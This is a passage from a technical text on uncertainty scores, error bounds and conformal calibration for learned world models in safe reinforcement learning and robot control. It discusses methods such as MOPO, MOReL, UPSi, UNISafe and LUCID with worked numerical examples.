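An agent can also use a surprise score in latent space once new images arrive. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026) added a monitor of this kind, called ACTUS, to a frozen DINO-WM planner in two simulated manipulation tasks. The researchers altered the tasks in 113 ways, for example by rotating or rescaling the effects of actions. ACTUS detected all 113 alterations, 104 of them within the first block of actions. It raised no alarms in held-out groups of unaltered runs. ACTUS also estimates the change and compensates for it. On the 30 standard alterations of a block-pushing task, this raised the planner's success rate from 54 to 72 per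 cent, compared with 78 per cent on the unaltered task.

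## What must be assumed before a score can bound model error?

A score can track model error well on average and still be far too small in a particular case. A safety guarantee therefore needs a bound, a number that the error at a given state and action cannot exceed, and data alone can't provide one.

### Two carts, one log

Suppose one cart's wheels slip above 12 newtons, as before, and a second cart has better tyres that grip up to 100 newtons. The recorded forces never exceed 10 newtons, so the two carts are equally likely to produce the same log. Apart from differences caused by the random initial weights, training an ensemble on that log gives the same networks for either cart, and so the same value for any score computed from the networks or the log.

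At 40 newtons, however, the model's error is 1.4 metres per second for the first cart and 0 for the second. A valid bound would have to be at least 1.4 for both. A third cart, whose controller reverses the motor above 30 newtons, would fit the log equally well and raise the error to 4. For any score, some environment matches the log and has a larger error. No score can therefore bound the error outside the data unless an assumption rules out some of these environments. Adding ensemble members or recording more data at the same forces doesn't change this.

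Weaker assumptions are enough where the log repeats the same state and action. If a state-action pair has two possible outcomes and the log contains 1,000 trials of it, the observed frequency lies within 0.043 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. This requires only that the trials are independent and the environment hasn't changed. But a speed measured to many decimal places almost never repeats, so a bound for continuous states has to rely on data from nearby points.

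The same limit applies to policies. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, construct environments in which the best policy spends a fraction ε of its discounted time on state-action pairs that are missing from the log. They prove that any policy learned from the log alone falls short of the best one by at least

R_max/(4(1−γ)²) · ε/ln(1/(1−γ)),

where R_max is the largest reward. The result holds for γ of at least 0.95 and sufficiently small ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.002, the shortfall is 1.09 R_max. The best policy spends the equivalent of only 0.2 steps on the missing pairs, out of a discounted total of 100, so a brief unfamiliar stretch can cost several times the reward available on it.

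### What smoothness buys

One way to rule out environments is to assume that the dynamics don't change abruptly. Ignore noise, and let f(x) be the real next state and f̂(x) the model's prediction for a state-action pair x. Suppose f and f̂ have Lipschitz constants L₁ and L₂, which here cover changes in both the state and the action. Let x₀ be the nearest recorded pair, at distance d from x. The distance from f(x) to f̂(x) is no longer than a detour through f(x₀) and f̂(x₀), so

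‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₀) − f̂(x₀)‖ + (L₁ + L₂)d.

If the model's error at the recorded pair is 0.02, both constants are 2 and the distance is 0.1, the error at the query is at most 0.02 + (2 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.42.

The right-hand side is a density score, the distance to the nearest neighbour, converted into units of error. It does not depend on ensemble disagreement. For the cart starting from rest, L₁ and L₂ are both 0.05 metres per second per newton, and a force of 40 newtons is 30 newtons from the nearest force in the log. The bound is therefore 3.0 metres per second, about twice the actual error of 1.4.

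*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) gets a tighter bound by applying the Lipschitz assumption to the error f − f̂. If the error has Lipschitz constant L and is at most e on the training data, then it is at most e + Lb at any point within distance b of the data. In the paper's one-dimensional example, L is 0.19 and the error stays below 0.19 on an interval of length 3. The cart model's error grows by 0.05 per newton once the wheels slip, so L is 0.05 and the bound at 40 newtons is 1.5.

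An engineer can compute an upper bound on L₂ from the network's weights, but L₁ and L depend on the environment, and the steepest change between recorded points gives only a lower bound on them. The model is almost perfect on the cart's log, so using this method to estimate L would give nearly zero, and with it an unjustified bound of nearly zero on the error at 40 newtons. The estimate is more reasonable in a region that the data cover densely, and *Planning with Learned Dynamics* relies on its model only in a region built around the training data.

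In some environments, L₁ is too large to give a useful bound. For example, a cart moving at 3 metres per second stops at once if it touches a wall, but is still moving at that speed if it ends its step a millimetre short. Over that millimetre, L₁ is 3,000 per second, so the bound is very large even close to the data.

### From one-step error to return

Suppose the engineer does have a bound on the one-step error. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, turns it into a bound on the return. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the total variation distance between model and environment is at most δ everywhere, then a policy's returns in the two differ by at most

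γδ/(1−γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a new fraction δ of the probability at every step. Soon it has misplaced more than all of it. They instead track how much of the two state distributions still coincides, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps, and obtain

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)).

The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99, where the highest possible return is 100.

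| One-step error δ | Original bound | Bound by Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

No better bound is possible from δ alone. Lobel and Parr describe an environment that stays forever in a state with reward 1, and a model that moves to a state with zero value with probability δ at each step. The two returns then differ by exactly the amount in the last column. An agent that chooses the best policy in its model can lose twice as much, because the model's value estimates may be too high for that policy and too low for the one that is best in the environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a sharper analysis can't help, so further progress has to come from how the model is trained.

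The lemma requires a δ that bounds the model's error at every state and action. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this maximum is hard to assess in practice, because the training loss measures error only on data from the policy that collected the log. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the state-action pairs a policy visits inside the model. A planner can generate those pairs itself, but it would need the real outcome distribution at each one to compute the error, so designers use a score instead.

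### Where the score replaces the error

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues that subtracts a penalty from the reward, rests on an exact formula for the gap between the two returns. Let V(s′) be the real value of continuing from s′. At each state and action, define

G(s,a) = (average V(s′) under the model) − (average V(s′) in the environment).

The model's return minus the real return equals γ times the discounted sum of G over the model's rollouts. For the cart at 40 newtons, the model predicts 2 metres per second instead of 0.6. If each metre per second adds 10 to future reward, G is 14.

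The agent knows neither V nor the real dynamics, so Yu and colleagues replace G with an upper bound, a constant c times the model error. One option is to assume that the value changes smoothly with the state, but they call this assumption "generally impossible to verify in our setting" and prefer to assume only that rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, c can be r_max/(1−γ) if the model error is measured as total variation distance.

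Their theorem then requires an admissible error estimator, a score u(s,a) that is at least as large as the model error at every state and action. With λ = γc, the policy that maximises the penalised return in the model has a real return of at least

(real return of π) − 2λ · (discounted sum of u over π's rollouts in the model)

for every policy π. The factor of 2 has two causes: the model may underrate π by up to λ times that sum, and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. If u is small along the paths of the policy that collected the log, the agent should do about as well as that policy or better.

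An admissible score doesn't always give a useful guarantee. A score of 1 everywhere is admissible because total variation never exceeds 1, but it doesn't distinguish accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99. If u is 0.0001 at every step, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 1.98 out of a possible 100. If u is 0.01 at every step, the bound is 198, which is more than the agent could lose.

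The working algorithm uses the maximum predicted variance instead, with no proof that it is admissible, so Yu and colleagues tune λ by hand and advise raising it if the score underestimates the error. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, penalties of this type now usually measure ensemble disagreement, which isn't admissible if the members share an error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that some substitute is unavoidable because the real dynamics are unknown, so nobody can calculate the model's distance from them. Lu and colleagues describe the result as a breakdown between theory and practice.

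The theorem still influences what applied researchers expect. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that well-calibrated uncertainty and a properly tuned λ should in theory allow only safe improvements on the policy in the data, but that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the data contain it.

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. In Kidambi and colleagues' theory, a pair is known only if the designer can guarantee that the total variation distance there is at most α. A push of 11 newtons would count as unknown unless the designer could guarantee that bound, even though the model is accurate there. Any unknown pair sends the imagined agent to a halt state, where it receives the worst possible reward forever.

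If the model's starting states are right, a policy's return in this pessimistic model exceeds its real return by at most

2γR_max α/(1−γ)².

Pessimism can also reduce the agent's return, because the agent may avoid a good policy that passes through unknown state-action pairs. Let T be the step at which the best policy first reaches such a pair. The reduction is at most 2R_max/(1−γ) times the average of γᵀ. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 73 R_max if T is always 100, but only 1.3 R_max if T is always 500.

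In the implementation, a pair is known if the largest difference between four networks' predictions stays below a tuned threshold. This test measures only how closely the networks agree. If all four make the same error and it exceeds α, the pair still counts as known, and the theorem no longer applies. Kidambi and colleagues compared the pessimistic and real returns during training on simulated robots, and the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the real one. This supports using disagreement in place of model error on those tasks, but the check required running the policies in the real environment.

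### Calibrated models and exploration

Some exploration methods with proven guarantees assume a calibrated model. With high probability, the inequality

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x)

must hold at every x simultaneously, where μ is the predicted mean, σ is the epistemic standard deviation and β is a known factor. An optimistic agent then plans as if the environment were the most rewarding one that these limits allow. If the plan disappoints, σ must have been large somewhere along the way, and the new data reduce it there.

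This assumption is much stronger than calibration on average, because a model whose limits contain 95 per cent of held-out outcomes can still fail at the few points that a planner selects.

When designers use ensemble disagreement as σ, a single β has to be large enough for the worst case. The five members that missed the cart's second motor had an error 21 times their standard deviation. At 40 newtons, the three straight-line members need a β of 43. If β is too small, an optimistic agent may never discover the second motor, just as an agent that explores wherever the members disagree may never discover it.

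### Gaussian processes and the number nobody knows

Mathematicians have proved inequalities of this form for Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts a function from data using a kernel k(x,x′), which sets how strongly the outputs at x and x′ should resemble each other. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The method gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every input x.

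Each kernel also defines a norm, a measure of how complex a function is by that kernel's standards. *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021), which uses the resulting bounds to keep a controller safe, describes the norm as a measure of how "well-behaved" the function is. If the true function's norm is at most B and the data contain no noise, then

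|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x).

With noise, the factor is larger and the bound holds with a chosen probability.

If the only recorded point is one length scale away from the query, σ is 0.80, so the error is at most 1.6 if B is 2 and 2.4 if B is 3. For a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the data lie but not on the recorded outcomes, so it is another density score, which B converts into a bound.

The remaining difficulty is therefore choosing B, the limit on the function's norm. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) generated a test function with a norm of 2 and set B to 3, the true norm plus a safety margin. An engineer with an unknown system can't set B this way, and the paper describes deriving it from engineering knowledge as ongoing work.

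B also depends on the kernel. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) notes that changing the kernel's settings can push the norm past a fixed limit. For the cart, no finite B is large enough under the squared exponential kernel, because every function with a finite norm under that kernel is perfectly smooth and the cart's response to force has a sharp bend at 12 newtons. The log stops at 10 newtons, so nothing in it would reveal this.

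*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) proposes to bound the norm by dividing the function's largest value by the kernel's smallest value over the region of interest. This can't work in general for the squared exponential kernel. Adding a ripple of height 0.01 to a function changes its largest value by at most 0.01, but the norm grows without limit as the ripple's wavelength shrinks.

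*Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* avoids B by assuming that the true function is a random sample from the Gaussian process. The engineer must then assume that the kernel describes the environment correctly. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) allows the kernel's settings to be uncertain, partly by limiting how much the predicted mean can change between settings, but the engineer must still choose the family of kernels.

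### UPSi: a safety proof built on an ensemble

Gaussian processes also become slow on large datasets, which is one reason to try to prove safety with neural networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that uses a probabilistic ensemble. At every step, the agent proposes an action and the filter plans a short sequence of actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every outcome along the way must satisfy the safety constraints, and the sequence must end in a terminal set, where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

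UPSi adds a constraint that the plan must stay in the certain set, where the ensemble members agree closely enough. It takes the merged variance V and the disagreement D from Infoprop and computes the same fraction,

K = V/(V + D).

A state-action pair counts as certain if K, averaged over the state's dimensions, is at least a threshold ξ. With ξ = 0.9, D can be as large as a ninth of V, so the filter accepts more disagreement where the predicted noise is larger.

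To cover every outcome, the filter surrounds the predicted path with a tube. When the state is a single number, the tube is an interval of radius r, and the formula for one step simplifies to

rₙ₊₁ = |F|rₙ + √(εV) + e_max.

F is the factor by which a step multiplies differences between states, after a feedback controller has steered the system back towards the path. The noise is at most √ε predicted standard deviations. The last term, e_max, covers the error from treating nonlinear dynamics as linear inside the tube, and calculating it requires known limits on how quickly the slope and the noise level change. For states with more than one dimension, the intervals become ellipsoids.

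If the cart's model predicts the true noise of 0.02 and the noise never exceeds three standard deviations, each step adds 0.06 metres per second to the radius. After ten steps, the radius is 0.6 if F = 1, or 0.39 if a controller reduces F to 0.9. This formula does not include the disagreement D. D determines where the filter may plan, but inside the certain set the filter treats the predicted mean as correct.

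Theorem 1 states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the plan. Inside the certain set, the theorem assumes, as Infoprop does, that the predicted variance covers the real noise and that the model has negligible bias. It also assumes that the dynamics, noise level and certainty measure vary smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change.

The full method also assumes that an initial controller already keeps the system safe in a region where its own data make the model certain, and that further training only improves the noise estimates and enlarges the certain set. With two more assumptions, about the tube and the terminal set, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that a filter that starts with a valid plan will always have one, so the system never violates its constraints.

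The negligible-bias assumption excludes shared errors, which disagreement can't reveal. At the speed of the cart's second motor, V is 0.0025 and D is 0.0002, so K is 0.93 and the pair counts as certain. With a limit of three standard deviations, the tube runs from 0.85 to 1.15 metres per second, but the real cart reaches 1.30. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumption is false here, but the filter would still approve the action. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that the assumption typically holds if the networks have enough capacity, citing the Infoprop experiments, but those experiments can't rule out bias on other systems.

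The researchers checked the tubes on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The ensemble had trained on 30,000 rollouts, enough to be highly accurate, and they supplied the true noise limit and smoothness constants. All 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside the tubes. This confirms the calculation for one starting state and one planned sequence when the assumptions hold.

For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter by dropping e_max and the feedback controller and requiring only the centre of the tube to stay in the certain set. When no valid plan existed, the filter could violate its constraints with a large penalty. If it still found no solution, it reused an earlier plan, and once that plan ran out, it let the agent's own action through. They state that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

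The next table compares this version with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty constraint. A failure to solve is a training step at which the filter found no plan. The last row gives the share of the predicted bell curve that each tube was meant to contain.

| Measure | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to solve, XMPSC | 0.56 per cent | 7.15 per cent | 0.65 per cent |
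| Failures to solve, UPSi | 0.04 per cent | 0.75 per cent | 0.42 per cent |
| Computing time per step, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.7 s | 10–26 s |
| Probability level of the tube, UPSi | 70 per cent | 95 per cent | 40 per cent |

Over eight training runs per task, agents with UPSi violated the safety constraints less often than agents with XMPSC, especially on the two harder tasks, and earned about as much reward as unfiltered agents. The certainty constraint may explain the improvement, but the researchers did not test UPSi with only that constraint removed. UPSi also intervened more often, and the researchers tuned its settings by grid search but took XMPSC's from the earlier paper. The theorem requires a tube that contains every outcome, and the drone's tube was far from meeting that requirement. The filter also takes 10 seconds or more per step, which is much too slow for a real drone.

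### Which assumptions can data test?

Data can refute most of these assumptions, but confirm them only where there are measurements.

| Assumption | Evidence against it | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| The smoothness constant or norm is below a limit | Recorded outcomes that change faster than the limit allows | Sudden changes between or beyond the records |
| The model has negligible bias where members agree | Held-out errors that don't average to zero there | Certain pairs that nobody has recorded |
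| The predicted variance covers the noise | Squared errors that exceed it on average | Unrecorded pairs |
| The noise never exceeds a limit | A single larger deviation | Rarer, larger deviations |
| The environment still behaves as it did in the log | New transitions with unusual errors | Actions not yet retried |

The bias test is the most useful for an ensemble because it directly measures errors the members share. With noise of 0.02 metres per second, 400 held-out transitions give the average error a standard error of 0.001, so a consistent bias of 0.005 would be detectable. But a bias of +0.1 at some speeds and −0.1 at others could average to zero, and the theorem requires negligible bias at each pair separately. The engineer therefore has to test small regions one by one, with enough data in each. Held-out trips by the same driver also contain the same unrecorded slope, so they would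 not reveal that error.

A limit on noise is similarly hard to confirm. If none of 1,000 independent transitions exceeds it, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 0.3 per cent of steps do. For the cart, which takes ten steps a second, that still allows an average of one violation every 33 seconds. Calibrated alarm thresholds are meant to limit how often errors occur in situations like those already sampled, which is easier than bounding every error.

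Physics may still strongly support an assumption that we can't test with the log. On a level track, a forward push of F newtons can't add more than 0.05F metres per second to a 2-kilogram cart in a tenth of a second, and slipping wheels don't drive it backwards. An engineer who has inspected the controller can also rule out the motor reversing at high force. Apart from the bumps, a push of 40 newtons from rest must therefore leave the cart moving at between 0 and 2 metres per second, so the model's prediction of 2 can't be wrong by more than 2 metres per second. That bound is loose, but it holds with either set of tyres.

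## What does calibrating the alarm threshold guarantee?

Engineers who can't bound the model error can still control how often an alarm sounds in familiar situations. They usually do this with conformal prediction, which Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The simplest version, split conformal calibration, sets the threshold using data held out from training.

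### From held-out scores to a threshold

Suppose the engineer holds n transitions out of training and computes the warning score for each. Let α be the share of familiar transitions that the detector should accept. The threshold κ is the ⌈(n + 1)α⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the detector flags any transition that scores above κ. With n = 199 and α = 0.95, (n + 1)α is 190, so κ is the 190th smallest score.

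The guarantee requires a new transition to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that the 200 scores are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. If it is among the lowest 190, it can't exceed κ, so the detector accepts the transition with probability at least 190/200 = 0.95. With fewer than 19 held-out transitions, the required rank is higher than the number of held-out scores, so κ is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

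This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. If the transitions are independent and the scores have no ties, the true acceptance rate reaches 0.95 for only about 54 per cent of calibration sets of this size, and it is below about 0.92 for one set in twenty. Using the 195th smallest score as the threshold instead increases the share of sets that reach 0.95 to 97 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly uses a stricter rank.

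The engineer must also choose α before seeing the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares choosing it afterward to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result.

### Why a random number passes the test

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method makes no assumptions about the model. The method also doesn't require the score to be informative. If the detector gave every transition a random score between 0 and 1, the ranking argument would still hold. Among 1,000 familiar predictions, 50 of them wrong, this detector would raise about 50 alarms and catch two or three of the errors.

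The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed detections, because the calibration set contains no examples of what the detector is supposed to catch. It doesn't limit model error either, since the procedure compares predictions with outcomes only if the score does. When all ensemble members share an error, their disagreement can stay below the threshold κ no matter how large the error is.

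The acceptance rate also needn't hold at each state. Suppose 5 per cent of the cart's log comes from a rough stretch where the ensemble members disagree more. The detector could flag every transition there and none elsewhere, and still accept 95 per cent overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction* cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate at every point for arbitrary continuous distributions. The engineer can calibrate separately on the rough stretch, but each group of states treated this way needs its own held-out data.

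Changing α makes a detector more or less cautious, but doesn't determine the failure rate. In the block-pulling test of Yu, Li and colleagues, the arm failed in 8.5 per cent of trials at α = 0.95 and 4.7 per cent at 0.90 when using the filter for their modified world model. Lowering α to 0.80 only reduced failures to 4.6 per cent, but raised the share of unfinished trials from 5.3 to 15.7 per cent. The filter for the original world model had the same guarantee at α = 0.90, but the arm failed more than twice as often as with the modified model's filter.

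### Calibrating the prediction error

The engineer can apply the same recipe to the prediction error, |v′ − μ|, instead of a warning score. If r is the 190th smallest of 199 held-out errors, a new outcome lies within r of the prediction with probability at least 0.95. For the cart, whose bumps have a standard deviation of 0.02, r is about 0.04 metres per second. Dividing each error by the disagreement before sorting gives intervals that widen where the members disagree.

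Calibrating on held-out errors gives a guarantee about accuracy, which calibrating disagreement does not. The guarantee also covers errors that all the members share inside the support, because a held-out error counts in full even if every member made it. But it requires the same exchangeability, without which errors can far exceed the calibrated radius. At 40 newtons, the cart's model is wrong by 1.4 metres per second, 35 times that radius.

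A planner can break exchangeability even when it stays within the support. If each of 20 candidate actions independently has a 5 per cent chance of an error above r, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A planner that searches for high predicted reward tends to choose such an action when the error inflates its predicted reward.

### UNISafe: treating uncertain predictions as failures

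Seo and colleagues built a calibrated threshold into UNISafe, the latent safety filter mentioned earlier. They first train DreamerV3 on recorded images and actions, along with a classifier that recognises visible failures. Then they freeze this world model and train five or ten separate networks to predict the next latent state. Ensembling the world model itself would have taken more compute, and its members would have had to learn a latent state that kept changing during training.

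The score is the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the members' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. It uses a form of entropy that has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves. When K members predict a single number with the same variance σ², the score is

u = −log[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)²/(4σ²))].

For the five cart predictions from earlier, u is 0.04. If their means were ten times further apart, u would be 1.13. With five predictions, u cannot exceed log 5 = 1.61.

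Successive transitions depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories. For each held-out trajectory in the simulated tasks, they find the score that 95 per cent of its transitions do not exceed, then apply the ranking rule to these scores. With 500 trajectories, the threshold is the 476th smallest score. With probability at least 0.95, this threshold accepts at least 95 per cent of the transitions in a new trajectory from the same distribution. They also considered using each trajectory's highest score, but found that noise in the scores made the threshold too loose.

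The filter combines this threshold with reachability analysis, which works out whether the robot can still avoid failure. Let ℓ(z) be negative when the classifier sees a failure in latent state z. The combined safety margin is

m = min{ℓ(z), c(κ − u)},

where c is a positive constant. It is negative after either a visible failure or a transition whose score exceeds κ. The value of a state is the lowest margin that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

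V = min{m, max over actions of V′},

where V′ is the value after the next predicted step. Seo and colleagues learn V and a fallback policy from imagined rollouts, using a slightly discounted version of this equation. Besides replacing unsafe actions at run time, one version of the filter stops the robot and asks for human help if even the fallback action scores above κ.

The researchers first tested UNISafe on a simulated car that had to avoid two zones that none of its 1,000 training trajectories entered. They knew the car's equations of motion, so they could calculate which states were truly safe. They calibrated several scores on the same held-out data and trained a filter with each score.

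| Score | Safe states classed as safe | Unsafe states classed as unsafe | Test drives without failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 93 per cent | 95 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Variance of the means | 88 per cent | 97 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Maximum predicted variance | 78 per cent | 88 per cent | 79 per cent |
| Density of latent state and action | 98 per cent | 87 per cent | 77 per cent |
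| Density of latent state alone | 99 per cent | 56 per cent | 64 per cent |

All five scores had the same kind of guarantee, but the share of unsafe states that the filters recognised varied widely. For the Jensen-Rényi score, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut that share from 95 to 43 per cent.

In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and its training data included a few failures. From 181 difficult starting points, it stayed safe in 82 per cent of drives with UNISafe and 63 per cent with a filter that ignored uncertainty. Over all starting points, the rates were about equal, at 97 per cent with UNISafe and 98 per cent with the other filter.

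The next test was the simulated block-pulling task. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 per cent | 41 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Visible failures only | 68 per cent | 30 per cent | 1 per cent |
| With variance of the means | 54 per cent | 18 per cent | 28 per cent |
| With Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72 per cent | 20 per cent | 8 per cent |

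The variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures than the Jensen-Rényi divergence but left many more attempts unfinished. With the better filter, the arm still failed in a fifth of attempts.

Using a real robot arm to play Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 8 per cent with UNISafe and 82 per cent with the filter that ignored uncertainty. UNISafe's threshold was calibrated on 30 held-out trajectories, with both levels set to 90 per cent. One in twenty calibration sets of that size would give a threshold for which the true share of trajectories that meet the limit is below about 80 per cent.

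Familiar transitions rarely score above the threshold, but most alarms can still be false if OOD transitions are rare. The guarantee therefore doesn't support Seo and colleagues' conclusion that transitions above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD". They do acknowledge that their guarantee covers the detector, not the whole safety system, and that predictions inside the support can still be wrong.

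### Planning for the worst plausible outcome

UNISafe evaluates a familiar action by the outcome the model predicts, although the same action can turn out well or badly. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg onto a plate. Whether the egg lands properly can depend on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot can't see. The paper's method, LUCID, chooses actions that remain safe under the worst outcome in a calibrated set.

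The set starts from the model's predicted distribution f over next latent states. An alternative distribution g belongs to it if

KL(g ‖ f) ≤ ε

and if g gives a probability of at most 0.01 to latent states whose density score exceeds a second threshold. The first condition keeps the alternative close to the prediction. For bell curves with equal variance, ε = 4.5 lets the mean move by up to three standard deviations. The second condition excludes latent states unlike any in the training data, which could otherwise make safe actions look disastrous.

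To choose ε, Seo and Bajcsy measure the Bayesian surprise described earlier, which is the KL divergence between what the encoder infers from each new image and what the model predicted. They therefore calibrate the prediction error itself. They take the highest value in each held-out trajectory and apply the ranking rule to these maxima. With 1,000 trajectories and a level of 0.99, ε is the 991st smallest maximum. With probability at least 0.99, every observed transition in a new exchangeable trajectory then has a surprise at or below ε. They calibrate the density threshold in the same way.

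A second network, the adversary, learns to shift the model's predictions towards failure, with penalties for leaving the set. The safety policy learns to avoid failure despite these shifts.

They tested this on a simulated car with two kinds of hidden disturbance. One randomly reversed the steering, and the other pushed the car sideways or lengthways. LUCID lowered the failure rate from 11.4 to 3.8 per cent with steering reversals, and from 21.8 to 2.1 per cent with pushes. The next table shows what happened when they changed the set.

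| Set | Unsafe states missed, reversals | Safe states flagged, reversals | Unsafe states missed, pushes | Safe states flagged, pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 4.6 per cent | 3.7 per cent | 6.6 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| ε halved | 13.6 per cent | 1.1 per cent | 27.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| ε doubled | 2.2 per cent | 12.6 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 73.3 per cent |
| No density condition | 0.1 per cent | 38.1 per cent | 0.0 per cent | 75.9 per cent |

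The density score therefore serves a different purpose here than in UNISafe. Without it, the filter became far too cautious, because the adversary could produce imagined failures that the real car would never have.

The researchers then simulated an arm that tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third, and varied the sliding block's weight, friction and bounciness. For one policy, LUCID cut the failure rate from 54 to 19 per cent and raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. A filter based on the model's ordinary predictions left the failure rate at 54 per cent. When the researchers replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 different physical settings, LUCID cut the failure rate from 47 to 11 per cent, but the success rate rose only from 33 to 34 per cent because LUCID mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

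On a real robot arm serving eggs, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. Seo and Bajcsy also used the adversary to choose among eight action sequences proposed by an existing policy, which raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent in 20 trials per method.

They warn that the adversary moves imagined rollouts away from the calibration data, which may weaken the guarantee. The penalties also don't strictly keep the adversary inside the set, and it can't generate outcomes that the world model never learned to represent.

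### Keeping the calibration valid when the policy changes

A new policy visits different states, so its transitions are no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones. The new policy may also depend on the calibrated threshold, which must be calibrated on data from that policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

If the total variation distance between the old and new transitions is d, the acceptance rate can fall by at most d. A guarantee of 0.95 becomes 0.65 when d is 0.3. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves a bound of this kind and finds that the actual rate stayed well above the bound in the paper's tests. But the engineer has to know d to use the bound. If a planner always chooses actions missing from the log, d is 1 and the bound allows any acceptance rate.

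Reweighting tries to correct for the change in policy. Each held-out transition is weighted by how often the new policy produces it, divided by how often the old one did. Suppose 90 per cent of the cart's held-out pushes are gentle, with errors below 0.02, and the other 10 per cent are hard, with errors spread evenly from 0.02 to 0.12. The ordinary 95 per cent radius is 0.07. If a new policy pushes hard half the time, that radius covers only 75 per cent of its errors. Giving the hard pushes a weight of 5 and the gentle ones 0.56 raises the radius to 0.11, which covers 95 per cent again.

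Reweighting the log cannot correct for a push of 40 newtons, because the log contains no such pushes. Even for cases the log does cover, the correct weights are hard to find. Mittal and Gupta point out that the weights must account for how often each policy reaches a state, as well as how it acts there. The engineer may know both policies' action probabilities, but how often the new policy reaches a state depends on the real dynamics, which the world model may have wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that such weights are difficult to estimate in high dimensions and that errors in the estimates invalidate the guarantee.

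Calibrating on whole trajectories, as UNISafe and LUCID do, allows for dependence between the steps of a trajectory, but new trajectories must still come from the same distribution as those used for calibration. It also uses data less efficiently, since a thousand transitions from ten trajectories count as only ten examples. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which predicts a policy's return, instead reweights segments of trajectories to correct for the passage of time and a change of policy. The reweighted segments are only approximately exchangeable.

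Another option is to recalibrate after each policy change. The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* starts with a large error radius and a cautious policy. In each round, it runs the policy, measures the largest prediction error in each trajectory, calculates a new radius and updates the policy. The method requires a safe starting policy, and fresh real data in every round.

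The new radius must also remain valid for the next policy, which hasn't yet produced any data. If the engineer knows that the update can raise any trajectory's score by at most 0.03, adding 0.03 to the threshold keeps the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* uses this principle, but the limit has to come from knowledge of how the system responds to the update.

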